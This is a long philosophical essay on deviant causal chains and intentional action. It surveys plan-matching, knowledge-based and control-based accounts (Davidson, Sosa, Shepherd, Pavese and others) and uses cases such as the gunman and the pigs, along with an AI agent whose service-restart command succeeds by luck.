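Skill can make up for even larger mistakes. Many cyclists believe that they turn right by steering right, but at speed they first steer briefly left, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. A cyclist who would deny doing this still turns right intentionally. Mele and Moser's condition about evidence allows for such cases, because an agent whose evidence about the process was wrong can instead meet it by manifesting a reliable skill.

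A mismatch between the planned route and the actual one does not alone show that a result was unintentional. If an AI agent believes that a restart command fixes a service by clearing its memory, but the command works by reopening a lost connection, the agent has still repaired the service intentionally. It knew that restarting tends to work, and it restarted the right service.

### Deviance as a matter of powers

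A different approach is to explain what makes a chain normal in general, without comparing it with a plan. In *Nondeviant Chains in Intentional Action* (1996), Shope analyses chains in terms of powers and the occasions on which things manifest them. A power is a capacity that a thing manifests in a characteristic way on the right occasion, as a fragile glass does when something strikes it and it breaks.

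Shope turned to this approach after rejecting solutions by Christopher Peacocke and David Lewis. Both had looked for a pattern in which a different intention, or a different scene in the case of seeing, would have led to a correspondingly different result. Keil separately objects that using such patterns to identify deviant chains would take better knowledge of how events would have turned out than the agent has when deciding what to do.

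Shope also argues that causal deviance is only one kind within a wider type. Fred's case fits this, since his final step involved no deviant causal chain. Shope claims that his analysis excludes such cases. Lumer similarly replaces "deviant causal chains" with "deviant realizations of intentions", since an agent can also go wrong through a false assumption, such as mistaking one person for another.

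The idea has some appeal in the gunman's case. A bullet manifests its power to wound when it enters a body, and in the pig case the bullet never did. But pigs have the power to trample people, and a loud bang is an ordinary cause of a stampede. Each step in this chain is as normal as the steps between pulling a trigger and wounding someone. To explain why the killing was unintentional, we have to say which powers the man meant to use, and that brings us back to his plan.

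### Whether anyone can state "the right way"

Davidson leaves open whether the problem raised by the pigs can be solved, although he is usually cited for the view that no one can say what the right sort of causal chain is. After discussing Armstrong's proposal, he writes, "I am not sure whether or not this difficulty can be overcome." He calls a related problem "insurmountable", that of causal chains inside the agent, which he illustrates with the climber who loosens his grip out of nerves. He is introducing the climber when he says that he despairs of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions.

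Davidson despaired of completing the list of causal conditions because he believed that no strict laws connect mental states with behaviour. A complete list would give us a law that whenever these conditions hold, a person performs an intentional action of a certain kind. He thought the word "cause" appears in the theory because we lack such laws.

Keil extends this pessimism to the case of the pigs, which he thinks is the harder one. A physiologist might one day discover what fails in the climber's control of his muscles. The gunman had no such failure, because his reasoning, nerves and muscles all worked normally. Physics does not provide an answer either, since no physical property makes one chain of events right and another wrong. Keil compares the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that people do not want them.

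Keil then argues that plans are like works of fiction, in which some details are undetermined. If Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about it. Likewise, the gunman's plan did not mention pigs, and actual events filled that gap. Many ways of filling such gaps are harmless and some are deviant, but Keil maintains that none of them contradicts any part of the plan. The gunman can make his intention specific enough to exclude what happened only afterwards, when he knows about it. What happened then deviates from the course of events that would have fitted this more specific intention.

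Keil argues that the gunman can't just say whatever suits him, because his state of mind beforehand already fixed what he would have said if a being with foreknowledge had asked him about the pigs. Keil accepts that his view is a problem for causal theorists like Davidson, who look for the cause of the movement in attitudes the agent had before he moved. On Keil's account, we identify the deviance through attitudes the agent expresses later.

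Keil's claim that the pigs contradict nothing in the plan is doubtful. Andreas Kemmerling put to him the case of a gunman who declares beforehand that he will kill his victim with a well-aimed shot to the head. Keil replied that if pigs kill this victim, the gunman has failed to do what he intended, so the case is not one of deviance. But almost anyone who fires at a person intends to hit him, whether or not he announces it. The original gunman missed, so he achieved his end but not by the means he intended. Keil is more convincing about plans that do leave some point open, as when a man pushes his victim off a bridge without thinking about piers.

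In one of several causalist replies to the pessimists, Barry separates two claims that critics often run together. The first is that we explain an intentional action by citing goals or reasons that caused it. The second is that we can restate all talk of goals and reasons in terms that do not mention them. The critics George Wilson and Scott Sehon describe the failure to define "the right way" as a failure of reduction, which affects only the second claim. A causal theorist can give up the second claim, as Davidson's own views suggest he did, and still hold that reasons cause actions. This reply protects the theory but does not help anyone decide a particular case.

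In *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien proposes that people count an action as intentional when the agent's desire for the outcome was a strong cause of it, and that they see the desire as a weak cause when the outcome was left to chance. This theory explains people's judgments by how strongly the desire influenced the result, rather than by whether the result came about by the right route.

In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell tries to say exactly what is wrong with the deviant chains. He borrows from Stephen Yablo the idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, described in neither more nor less detail than the effect required. If a pigeon trained to peck at all red things pecks at a scarlet triangle, the proportional cause is that the triangle was red, because the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red. McDonnell argues that deviant chains break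 this rule. The climber's thought of dropping his companion unnerved him, but any thought of deliberately harming someone would have done so. It was a fluke that what he did out of nerves matched the details of his thought. McDonnell concludes that a causal theorist can exclude deviant chains by requiring every link to be proportional.

McDonnell does not discuss the pigs, but his idea applies well to them. The pigs bolted because of a loud bang, and a firework would have had the same effect, so the man did not need to be aiming a gun at his victim. Similarly, the watchdog would have rebooted the machine after any crash of the right kind, so it made no difference that the AI agent was trying to restart the web service.

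Taken strictly, however, the proportionality requirement also excludes ordinary actions. McDonnell admits that drinking hemlock is not the proportional cause of Socrates' death, since many other poisons would have killed him. By this standard, a murderer who used hemlock would not have killed intentionally. One remedy is to describe each cause as generally as the effect allows and then compare that description with the plan. "Giving him poison" still fits the murderer's plan, whereas "making a loud noise" does not fit the gunman's. This gives plan-matching accounts a rule they had lacked for how much detail to compare. The rule's implications are less clear for a marksman firing from a great distance, because only a tiny range of angles would have hit the target and his plan did not specify them.

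## Asking whether the agent knew how the result would come about

Plan-matching accounts compare what the agent had in mind with what happened. Other philosophers think that what the gunman lacked was knowledge. He got the death he wanted, but did not know that he would get it by frightening pigs. This approach draws on the theory of knowledge, where philosophers have discussed a similar kind of accident since 1963.

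### A true belief that is not knowledge

Before 1963, philosophers commonly analysed knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, you know that it is raining if you believe it, it is true, and you have good grounds for believing it. That year, Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In the first, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* uses as its main example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president tells Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but almost all philosophers who study knowledge deny that he knew it.

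The pig case has the same structure. It is a *practical Gettier case*, in which an intended result comes about but the agent does not achieve it intentionally.

| Knowledge | Smith | Action | The gunman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The person who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket | Intention | To kill the man by shooting him |
| Truth | Smith gets the job and has ten coins | Result | The man dies |
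| Justification | The president's word and a count of Jones's coins | Sensible plan | Aim a loaded gun at the man and fire |
| Knowledge | Missing | Intentional achievement | Missing |

The parallel has limits. A belief is correct if it fits the world, whereas an intention succeeds if the world comes to fit it. The gunman's shot caused the death, so luck can affect the causal chain between his act and its result. Smith's case has no such chain, because his belief did nothing to put coins in his pocket.

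Good grounds also matter more for knowledge than a sensible plan does for intentional action. A true belief without any grounds is a lucky guess, not knowledge. But suppose a man locked out of his house tries an old key from another house, with no reason to think it will fit. If it turns the lock, most of us would say he opened the door intentionally, however silly the attempt was.

### The Knowledge Hypothesis

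In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) defend the *Knowledge Hypothesis*, that intentional action is partly explained by knowledge about how to perform it. By this they mean knowledge of the fact that a certain means is a way to perform the action.

They support it with an example from Katherine Hawley. Susie believes that she can annoy Joe by smoking, but he is actually annoyed by her tapping on her cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. She annoys him, but she does not seem to do it intentionally. Pavese and colleagues suggest that this is because she does not know that tapping the box annoys him, and so does not know the means.

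They credit this kind of argument partly to Gibbons (2001), in *Knowledge in Action*. Gibbons imagines Alice stopping her car at a red light. To explain why she *tried* to stop, we need only her desire to avoid an accident and her belief that pressing the pedal will stop the car. Pavese (2021) describes a long tradition in the philosophy of mind that uses beliefs and desires to explain only attempts. But explaining why Alice *stopped* requires something more, because a double with the same beliefs and desires, in a car with faulty brakes, would try just as hard and roll into the junction.

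Gibbons argues that the missing element is more than the truth of a belief such as Alice's about the pedal. He cites unintentional actions, actions that succeed by luck, and deviant causal chains. He concludes that knowledge is as indispensable as belief and desire in explaining intentional action, and that its role is causal.

The gunman believed that firing at the man would kill him. This was true, since firing did kill him, and if the gunman was a fair shot he had good grounds for believing it. But it was true only because of a herd he had not noticed, so he did not know it, just as Smith did not know about the coins. He also believed, falsely, that the bullet would kill the man. Unlike simple plan-matching accounts, this diagnosis does not depend on how much detail his plan contained.

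Susie's case is less clear than the gunman's. She always taps the box when she smokes, so her method works every time, and she may have often seen it work. In this she resembles the people who took aspirin with a false theory about it, except that they knew it was the aspirin that worked, whereas she is wrong about which of her actions annoys Joe. But if she had merely noticed that he gets cross whenever she sits down beside him and smokes, it would be hard to deny that she knew a way to annoy him.

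The hypothesis is only that knowledge is part of the explanation. The climber whose nerves loosened his grip knew how to let go of a rope, but he did not let go intentionally.

### What people say about lucky success

Pavese and colleagues also tested whether people without philosophical training share these judgements. They recruited participants in the United States online. Each person read one short story, either a control version, in which the agent acts on accurate information, or a lucky version, in which the agent's belief is true only by luck. Participants then rated, from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that the agent knew the relevant fact, knew how to perform the action and did it intentionally.

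- **Email.** Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. In the lucky version, a trustworthy friend wrongly tells him that Ed got it, and he misremembers Susan's email address as Ed's. Susan got the promotion, so his message to "Our New Supervisor" reaches the right person. In the control version he is right about both. Two similar stories involved a postal address and a phone number.
- **Lottery.** Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose a company lottery in which the prize is a cruise. In the lucky version, he picks one number out of a million and trusts to the odds. In the control version, he knows which number the company's chief executive has arranged to win, and picks another.
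- **Desert.** Mary, a guide, leads a lost group north towards what looks like water. In the lucky version she has seen a mirage, but there happens to be a hidden pool in that direction.
- **Clock.** Silvia, a wartime spy, must send a signal at exactly 4pm. In the lucky version her clock stopped exactly 24 hours before she looks at it.

The table gives the average ratings, with the control version first and the lucky version second.

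| Story | People | Knew the fact | Knew how | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and similar stories | 478 | 33 / −14 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Lottery | 157 | 42 / 15 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Desert | 159 | 9 / −26 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
| Clock | 157 | 40 / −12 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
| Clock, reworded | 158 | 41 / −13 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

In every story, people were much less willing to call the lucky success intentional, with gaps of about 30 to 53 points. Luck also lowered the ratings for knowing how, except in the first clock study. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants there took "knows how to send the signal at exactly 4pm" to be about Silvia's usual abilities. When they asked instead whether she knew how to do it on that Tuesday using her device, luck lowered the ratings by 15 points.

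Pavese and colleagues chose the later stories to exclude rival explanations. Nothing interrupts the course of events when Alvin loses a fair lottery, so his story avoids the objection that the result came about by a deviant route, which one might raise about the email. Mary and Silvia did what they planned to do, so their stories avoid the objection that nobody can plan to lose a fair lottery. A statistical analysis also suggested that luck affected the ratings for intentional action partly by affecting the ratings for knowledge. The researchers infer that people's judgements about intentional action depend partly on their judgements about knowledge.

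The experiments support this inference, but not decisively. The lucky versions of the lottery, desert and clock stories use the phrases "pure luck" or "incredible luck" to describe the agent's success, and participants may have reacted to those words. The email story contains no such phrase and belongs to the study with the largest gap, so the wording cannot explain all the results. But Alvin meant to congratulate Ed, so a plan-matching account could also explain that story. Each participant also gave all three ratings on one page, so the statistical analysis cannot show which judgement influenced which.

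The averages also count against a strict version of the hypothesis, that people never call an action intentional unless they think the agent had the relevant knowledge. In the lucky clock stories, participants on average denied that Silvia knew the time but leaned slightly towards saying that she sent the signal at 4pm intentionally. The results suggest that an agent's knowledge can matter even when the route is normal. But no story includes an interruption like the stampede, so the results do not directly test how much knowledge matters in cases like the gunman's.

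### Surprises and flukes

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier made a stronger claim, that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this without observing herself. Her claim is about knowing what one is doing, whereas the Knowledge Hypothesis is about knowing a means of doing it.

Davidson gave the best-known counterexample to Anscombe's claim. A man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor is confident that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson thought that if the man is making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

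*Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) examines a defence of Anscombe by Michael Thompson and Will Small, who distinguish two versions of the story. In the ordinary version, the man can check the bottom sheet and, if the impression has not gone through, write again on the remaining paper. He then knows all along that he is making ten copies, just as a driver can know she is driving to your house even while she makes a wrong turn. In the other version, he has only one attempt. Thompson and Small agree that he then does not know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally if he succeeds. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket.

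Kirley replies that this confuses a success that surprises the agent with a fluke, which is roughly a success that was not fully in the agent's power. Someone who bets against one face of a die, like Mike betting against two sixes, will probably win and would hardly be surprised, but Kirley counts the win as a fluke. Conversely, a dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be so nervous at the recital that she expects to get it wrong. If she gets it right, she is surprised, but she has done it intentionally.

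Kirley distinguishes these cases by whether the agent has know-how. The dancer used an ability that she doubted she had. The copier is like her, because his success would show that he can make ten copies at once and could do so again in similar circumstances. Kirley thinks that Thompson and Small tacitly and mistakenly assume that anyone who knows how to do something also knows that she knows how.

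Pavese and colleagues can accept much of this. They suggest that even if the copier does not know how to make carbon copies, he knows how to do things that are possible means of making them, such as pressing hard enough.

Kirley's distinction works well for the gunman. If he watches from a distance and sees the man drop, he may assume that he hit him and not be surprised, but the death is still a fluke because he was not using any ability to kill people with pigs. We should not explain the fluke only by saying that he could not repeat his success, since with the same herd in the same place, another wild shot might well kill someone.

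### Skilled people who often fail

Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, think Davidson's copier is a poor example because Davidson says too little about the copier's control. They use a baseball player instead, Pujols, whom they describe as the greatest hitter of all time. Pujols intends to hit a home run, which means hitting the ball out of the field of play, and believes that he is doing so as he swings. He reads the pitch, times his swing and makes contact, all with superb control, and the ball flies out. Shepherd and Carter judge that he hit the home run intentionally but never knew that he was hitting one.

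Shepherd and Carter switch from home runs to base hits because one could object that home runs are too rare for anyone to hit one intentionally. Even the most frequent home-run hitters succeeded in only about one in eleven attempts. In a base hit, the batter hits the ball and reaches first base before the fielders can stop him. In 2003, the real Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9% of his attempts, against 26.3% for the average major-league player. It is hard to believe that all 212 of his hits that year were too lucky to be intentional. Yet he could not have known, as he swung, that he was getting a hit, because he failed nearly two times out of three.

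They give many everyday examples of the same kind. Beth tries to crack eggs without spilling any yolk and often fails. Jerry tries to lift a rubbish bag into a bin without scratching his elbow and succeeds only sometimes. When these people succeed, they do so intentionally.

Shepherd and Carter's explanation is that knowledge is compatible with less risk than intentional action is. Many epistemologists hold that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief in that way. Intentional success requires control, and someone can exercise a great deal of control over an action that could easily have failed.

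A defender of Anscombe could deny that knowledge must be safe. Shepherd and Carter answer that Pujols would lack knowledge on other theories too. One theory requires a person to be able to rule out the relevant ways of being wrong, and Pujols cannot rule out that he is hitting the ball straight to a fielder. Ernest Sosa's theory requires knowledge to come from a highly reliable competence, and his success rate of below 40% is far too low.

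Pavese had suggested a different defence in 2020, that the agent need only know that she is *sufficiently likely* to succeed by the means she is using. An archer on a gusty day may not know that he will hit the target, but he can know that he probably will. Shepherd and Carter reply with two basketball players who sometimes score intentionally without knowing their odds. Ticha has a 50% chance of making a certain shot but thinks it is about 25%, and Marcus makes 35% of his shots but is sure that every one will go in.

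Whether the batter and the gunman pass the test depends on what exactly the agent must know. If he must know that this attempt will succeed, the gunman fails, but so does every batter. If he need only know that what he is doing is *a* way of getting the result, Pujols, Ticha and Marcus all pass, but so does the gunman, who knows that shooting at people is a way of killing them. The same ambiguity affected the clock study, where participants thought that Silvia knew in general how to send a signal on time.

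A better requirement is that the result come about by a means the agent knew could produce it. Pujols got his hit with a kind of swing that he knew could produce hits. The gunman caused the man's death by frightening a herd, which he did not know was a way to kill him. This requirement gives the right verdict in both cases, but only because it compares the actual route with what the agent knew. It is a plan-matching account with a knowledge condition added, and it still needs a rule for how finely to describe the means.

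### Luck in how the agent learned the method

Some people have a sound method only because they were lucky in how they learned it. Yuri Cath gives the example of Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from written instructions that are correct only because of a printing error. Charlie then changes a bulb without trouble, so he clearly can do it, although his belief about how to do it seems too lucky to be knowledge.

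In *Revisionary intellectualism and Gettier* (2015), Cath concludes that knowing how to do something is a special, practical kind of knowledge of facts, and that this kind of knowledge is compatible with the luck in Gettier cases. He discusses Bob, a pilot whose training involved faulty simulators and lucky accidents but who is now as reliable as any other pilot. Jason Stanley had argued that Bob does not fly intentionally, comparing his case to deviant causal chains. Cath finds this very implausible, because nothing need go wrong between Bob's intention to fly and his flying.

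Pavese and colleagues doubt that Charlie's case is a clear example of the kind of luck that excludes knowledge. In an earlier experiment, Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd told participants that Charlie had happened to pick the only genuine manual from a shelf of fakes. Participants tended to agree both that he knew how to change a bulb and that he knew that the method in the manual was a way of doing it. So they may not have seen him as having know-how without knowledge of facts. This objection works better against the experiment than against Cath, because in Cath's version of the case Charlie relies on a printing error.

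Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, go further and argue that we can have the control we need for intentional action without knowing what we are doing or how to do it. One of their examples is Ichiro, who hits very well against left-handed pitchers who throw fastballs and very badly against everyone else. He has control when he faces such a pitcher, although he does not know how to hit in general.

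In their other example, Ichiro faces a pitcher who throws underhand, a style he has never seen. He has no opinion about whether his usual method will work, but he uses it and makes contact. He did not know beforehand that it was a way of hitting this kind of pitch, but his success was not luck. One could reply that he knew it was a way of hitting baseballs and that this is enough. Carter and Shepherd accept that such knowledge often helps, but think a theory requiring only knowledge of *some* useful things explains very little.

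Carter and Shepherd do agree with their opponents' verdict on a case closer to the pigs. Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché statue. The arrow passes through the statue and kills a real deer standing directly behind it. Bob Beddor and Pavese, who invented the case, say that Artemis does not control her shooting of the deer because she does not know that she is shooting one. Carter and Shepherd accept that she lacks both the control and the knowledge, but deny that the lack of knowledge explains the lack of control.

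To show this, they change the story so that Artemis sees ten real deer, nine of them protected by invisible force fields. She happens to aim at the unprotected one and hits it with her usual skill. Her belief that she is shooting a deer is now unsafe, because she could easily have picked another, but they think she still controls the shot. Luck intervened to make her shot succeed in the original story, whereas here the danger is only in her surroundings and never affects the arrow.

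### Where the verdicts agree and differ

The gunman's luck was of the intervening kind, so he did not kill intentionally on either view. Defenders of the Knowledge Hypothesis say he did not know how the man would die, and their opponents can say he had no control over the stampede. The same is true of the AI agent whose mistaken restart command led a watchdog to reboot the machine. It did not know that its command would cause a reboot, and it had no control over what the watchdog did. We can judge standard cases of consequential deviance without deciding whether knowledge explains control or control explains knowledge.

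The two sides differ when events follow the agent's plan but the agent's information was right by accident. Suppose a stranger amuses himself by telling the gunman a made-up story that wild pigs are resting behind a certain hedge and will charge at the sound of a shot. By coincidence, the story is true. The gunman fires into the air, and the pigs charge and trample his victim. On a plan-matching account, the killing is intentional, and Cath's view of Charlie suggests the same verdict. On a strict version of the Knowledge Hypothesis, it is not intentional, because the gunman only happened to be right about the pigs. The strict verdict seems wrong, since he meant to use the pigs to kill the man and did so.

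An AI agent could be in the same position if it took the name of a web service from an out-of-date document. Suppose the name was wrong when someone wrote it down, but an engineer has since renamed the service and happened to choose that name. The agent issues the restart command, and the right service restarts. A reviewer can conclude that the agent restarted the service intentionally, but should also ask where it got the name before deciding whether to trust it with the next repair, because the document may contain other names that are still wrong.

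## Asking whether the result came from skill and control

Critics of the Knowledge Hypothesis can say that the gunman did not kill intentionally because he had no control over the pigs. To test that explanation, we need to define control independently of whether the killing was intentional. The philosopher Ernest Sosa appeals to the agent's competence, while Shepherd asks how often the agent would succeed if the circumstances varied. The two accounts agree about cases like Davidson's pigs but disagree about strange mechanisms that work every time, such as a herd that would trample the victim at every shot.

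### Success that manifests competence

An archer shoots well, but a gust of wind blows her arrow off course. Another gust blows it back and it hits the target. Her shot was skilful and successful, but luck with the wind seems to explain the hit more than her skill does.

Sosa has three terms for what can go right in such a case, which Neta (2015) explains for beliefs in *Judgment and Agency*, a review of Sosa's book of the same name. A belief is *accurate* if it is true. It is *adroit* if it comes from exercising a competence, an at least minimally reliable ability to get things of that kind right. It is *apt* if its accuracy manifests the competence that produced it. The terms also apply to actions if we count an act as accurate when it achieves its aim.

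| Case | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marksman shoots his victim dead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A marksman misses because of a faulty sight, and pigs trample the victim | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hopeless shot misses, and pigs trample the victim | Yes | No | No |
| Smith concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket | Yes | Yes | No |

Sosa holds that an agent does something intentionally only if her success is apt, meaning that it manifests her competence. He offers this as an account of what Davidson called "the right sort of route". The gunman's victim died, but the death did not manifest any skill in shooting. The climber whose nerves loosened his grip did not exercise any competence.

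Sosa (2015), in *On Metaphysical Analysis*, offers a single solution for causal deviance in action, perception and knowledge. The problem about perception comes from Paul Grice, who held that we see an object only if it causes our experience. Suppose a lamp falls on a man's head and the blow makes him hallucinate a lamp. The lamp caused an experience that matches it, but he does not see the lamp. In all three fields, someone can get something right through ability or by luck. This breadth is a reason to take Sosa's diagnosis seriously, because a plan-matching account can't explain what goes wrong with the lamp, since seeing something does not involve a plan.

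Neta points out that Sosa's three assessments apply to mechanisms as well as agents. A heart can pump blood successfully and competently, and its success can manifest its competence. Its pumping is then apt, but not intentional. Sosa distinguishes the two cases by saying that agents act by choice and hearts do not, but Neta finds no explanation in Sosa's book of what choice adds. So aptness alone does not make an action intentional. We also need to know the agent's plan to decide which result to ask about.

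### Whether "manifests" hides the problem

The archer's hit did depend on her competence, because the gusts would not have carried the arrow to the target if she had not released it at the right angle and speed. So success must not only depend on her competence but also come from it in the right way, and "in the right way" is the phrase Sosa was trying to explain.

Sosa responds to the threat of circularity by treating manifestation as a basic relation, which we can recognise but not define. In his example, someone drops a fragile glass, and just before it hits the floor, a ray powerful enough to shatter an iron dumbbell destroys it. The glass was fragile and it broke, but its breaking did not manifest its fragility. We can see this without a theory, and Sosa thinks we can likewise see that the archer's wind-blown hit did not manifest her skill.

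The reply does make some progress. Shope's analysis did not specify which powers the result had to manifest. Sosa requires the competence to be the agent's own, which excludes the pigs' power to trample people.

The appeal to competence helps less with disputed cases. If a gunman's bullet bounces off a wall and kills his victim, someone who thinks he killed intentionally will say that the killing manifests his marksmanship, and someone who thinks he did not will deny it. In such cases we seem to decide whether the success manifests competence by first deciding whether it was intentional. Shepherd grants that relying on intuition here has some attraction, since we also pick out deviant cases by intuition, but he warns that such intuitions can easily mislead.

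### Results that vary with the agent's aim

Another explanation of the difference is that when a marksman hits his victim, small changes in what he does would have changed the result correspondingly. Conditions that require such a pattern are called *sensitivity conditions*. Christopher Peacocke required a one-to-one match between what explains a piece of behaviour, such as an intention, and the behaviour itself. John Bishop required that the agent's behaviour would have differed correspondingly over a sufficiently wide range of different intentions.

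Bishop wrote about the link between an intention and a bodily movement, but we can extend the idea to distal results. The table compares an accurate shot with the stampede.

| What the gunman might have done | Result with an accurate shot | Result with the pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the victim's leg | The bullet hits the leg | The pigs trample the victim as before |
| Aimed at another man ten metres away | The bullet hits the other man | The pigs still trample the first man |
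| Seen the victim step aside and moved the gun to follow him | The bullet hits the victim in his new place | The pigs run where they would have run anyway |
| Held his fire | Nobody dies | Nobody dies |

The man's shot caused the victim's death by stampeding the pigs, but where they ran did not depend on where he was aiming or what he saw, because the bang would have been the same whichever way the gun pointed. If he had killed the victim with an accurate shot, the result would have carried information about his aim.

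The sensitivity requirement still seems too strict in some cases. Scott Sehon describes a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and does. He might have moved it at the same speed if he had intended 69 or 71, but he still moved it intentionally. Erasmus Mayr uses this case against Peacocke's one-to-one match. The case may not count against Bishop's version, because the pitcher would presumably have thrown more slowly if he had intended 40.

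Mayr then describes two people who intend to wiggle their ears. One can wiggle them in only one way, with no control over speed or direction. The other lacks the ability, but on this occasion his intention makes his ears wiggle by some deviant route. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and the movement doesn't depend on the intention in any finer way. A sensitivity condition therefore has to treat the two alike, although only the first person wiggled his ears intentionally. Shepherd replies that the two differ over more occasions, because the person with the ability could do it again and the other presumably could not.

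Sensitivity can also be present when the result is not the agent's doing. Suppose a herdsman watches the gunman and, whenever the gunman misses, drives his pigs at whoever the gun was pointing at. The death now varies exactly with the gunman's aim, but if he knows nothing about the herdsman, it is still odd to say that he killed the victim intentionally. Bishop recognised that a second person could produce this kind of pattern in an agent's own bodily movements. He therefore required feedback to the agent's mental processes, a form of guidance while acting, but this requirement does not help with a bullet in flight.

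Shepherd has a different objection to Bishop. Someone might be able to carry out one plan in many conditions but fail at any slight variation of it. A pianist, for example, might have learned a single piece by rote and be unable to play it in another key. If she plays the piece well tonight, she is exercising control. Her skill is limited because she cannot carry out other plans, but that does not make tonight's performance an accident. Shepherd therefore holds the plan fixed and varies the circumstances.

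### Shepherd's account of control

Shepherd starts with the *plan-state*, a mental state that represents something as to be done and helps to bring it about. It must belong to the agent as a whole, not to a subsystem such as early visual processing. Following Brand, he says a plan has a set of types of behaviour, an ordering that shows which depend on which, and a specification of which results are goals. The goals matter because two people can follow the same cake recipe, one to make a cake and the other to test the recipe. Specifying the goals also lets us measure someone's success at the goal separately from her success at the planned means.

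A person can achieve a goal without having control over it. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a terrible batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. To tell whether he had any control over this, we ask whether he could do it again if the ball came in slightly faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles were a little more tired. He would nearly always fail.

An agent's degree of control over a goal is her success rate across a set of circumstances in which she acts on a plan to achieve it. Suppose Bill throws a dart 100 times, intending each time to hit the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, so his control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control over landing within those distances is 0.46 and 0.82.

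These success rates are meaningful only if the set of circumstances is *well selected*. The set must be large enough that adding more cases would not change the rate much, and we must specify what stays the same and what varies. Bill might have a success rate of 0.8 at a task when calm and 0.26 when anxious. Shepherd treats an agent's control as something like a chart of success rates under different conditions, with no single true figure behind them.

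This tells us how much control someone has in general, but deviance concerns a single event. Shepherd gives the example of Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. His success seems abnormal if we consider only his anxiety, since anxious people like him usually do badly at the task, but normal if we consider only his rest, since rested people like him usually do well. Shepherd's solution is to start with everything in Tormund's actual circumstances that affects the outcome, including his anxiety and rest. We then build a causal model of how those factors could have varied, with probabilities where we can estimate them. The result is a *comprehensive set* of circumstances.

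Shepherd can then define non-deviant causation. An agent's plan causes her behaviour non-deviantly on a particular occasion if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The degree to which her behaviour matches the plan, or some part of it, is within the normal range for her across the comprehensive set.
2. The behaviour comes about by causal pathways that, when taken, lead to that degree of match often enough across the set.
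3. The plan is among the causes of the behaviour.

Suppose the gunman is a fair shot. In 100 variations of his circumstances, he kills the victim with a bullet 60 times and misses 40 times, and after one of the misses the pigs trample the victim. The death is within his normal range, since the victim dies 61 times out of 100. The plan also caused the shot. But only one of the 40 misses led to a death through a stampede, so the condition about pathways fails. The success rate alone would not be enough, because a fair shot can get a normal result by an abnormal route.

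In *The contours of control*, Shepherd reached the same conclusion about consequential deviance, arguing that agents would have very low success rates if they relied on such routes. His example is a golfer whose ball lands on the fairway after bouncing off a tree.

For Shepherd, intentional action requires a good plan as well as control. A plan is good if following it is a reliable way to do the thing in question, and an action is intentional if the agent exercises enough control in making her behaviour fit such a plan. Suppose LeBron plans to fly to Los Angeles, but gives his driver the wrong airport and boards the wrong plane. Strong winds blow the plane off course, and it lands in Los Angeles. Shepherd thinks we might well judge that LeBron did not get there intentionally. LeBron's mistake is like that of the AI agent that names the wrong service in its restart command.

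The account avoids Sosa's undefined relation, but someone has to judge which factors to vary, by how much, and how often is "often enough". Shepherd admits that such models will often be rough. In the pig case, much depends on whether the herd is a fixed feature of the circumstances. A comprehensive set will contain few stampedes if pigs rarely visit that field, but many if they live there and bolt at any loud noise.

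### Easy, rare, strange and partly deviant successes

Some goals are so easy that almost anything would achieve them. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce random movements. It intends to fall, and any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that its plan causes the fall non-deviantly, even though no particular movement is under its control. The plan was only to fall, and every way of carrying it out works. On Shepherd's account, if nearly any shot into the canyon would be fatal, the death caused by the man who fires there expecting to kill one way or another is also non-deviant, even though he could not have said what would cause it.

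Rare successes pose the opposite problem for the account. If an agent succeeds only 4% of the time, success is abnormal for her, so it may seem that every success must be deviant. Shepherd replies that if the hits come about differently from the misses, we can study the two groups separately. If they do not, both hits and misses are non-deviant, and the hits also involve some luck. Shepherd earlier made a related point about Dwight, a basketball player who makes half his free throws. If one shot goes in and another hits the rim, and they differ only by random noise, Dwight exercised no more control in the shot that went in.

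This answer does not fit easily with the definition, which requires pathways that lead to the result "with sufficient frequency". A rate of 4% is sufficient only if the standard is very low, and a standard that low may also admit some deviant routes. In the invented figures above, the stampede killed the victim after 2.5% of the misses. Comparing pathways, as Shepherd does at the start of his reply, is a better way to separate a long-range marksman from the gunman. The marksman aims as well as he can whether he hits or misses, and his rare hits occur when the bullet happens to fall within the narrow range that hits the target. In the gunman's case, the stampede rather than a bullet causes the death.

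A strange route can also be reliable. Shepherd imagines a basketball player, Kawhi, whose shots always bounce several times on the rim in unexpected ways and still go in much of the time. He classifies these successes as non-deviant. The bounces surprise us only because we compare Kawhi with other players, and among his own shots they are normal.

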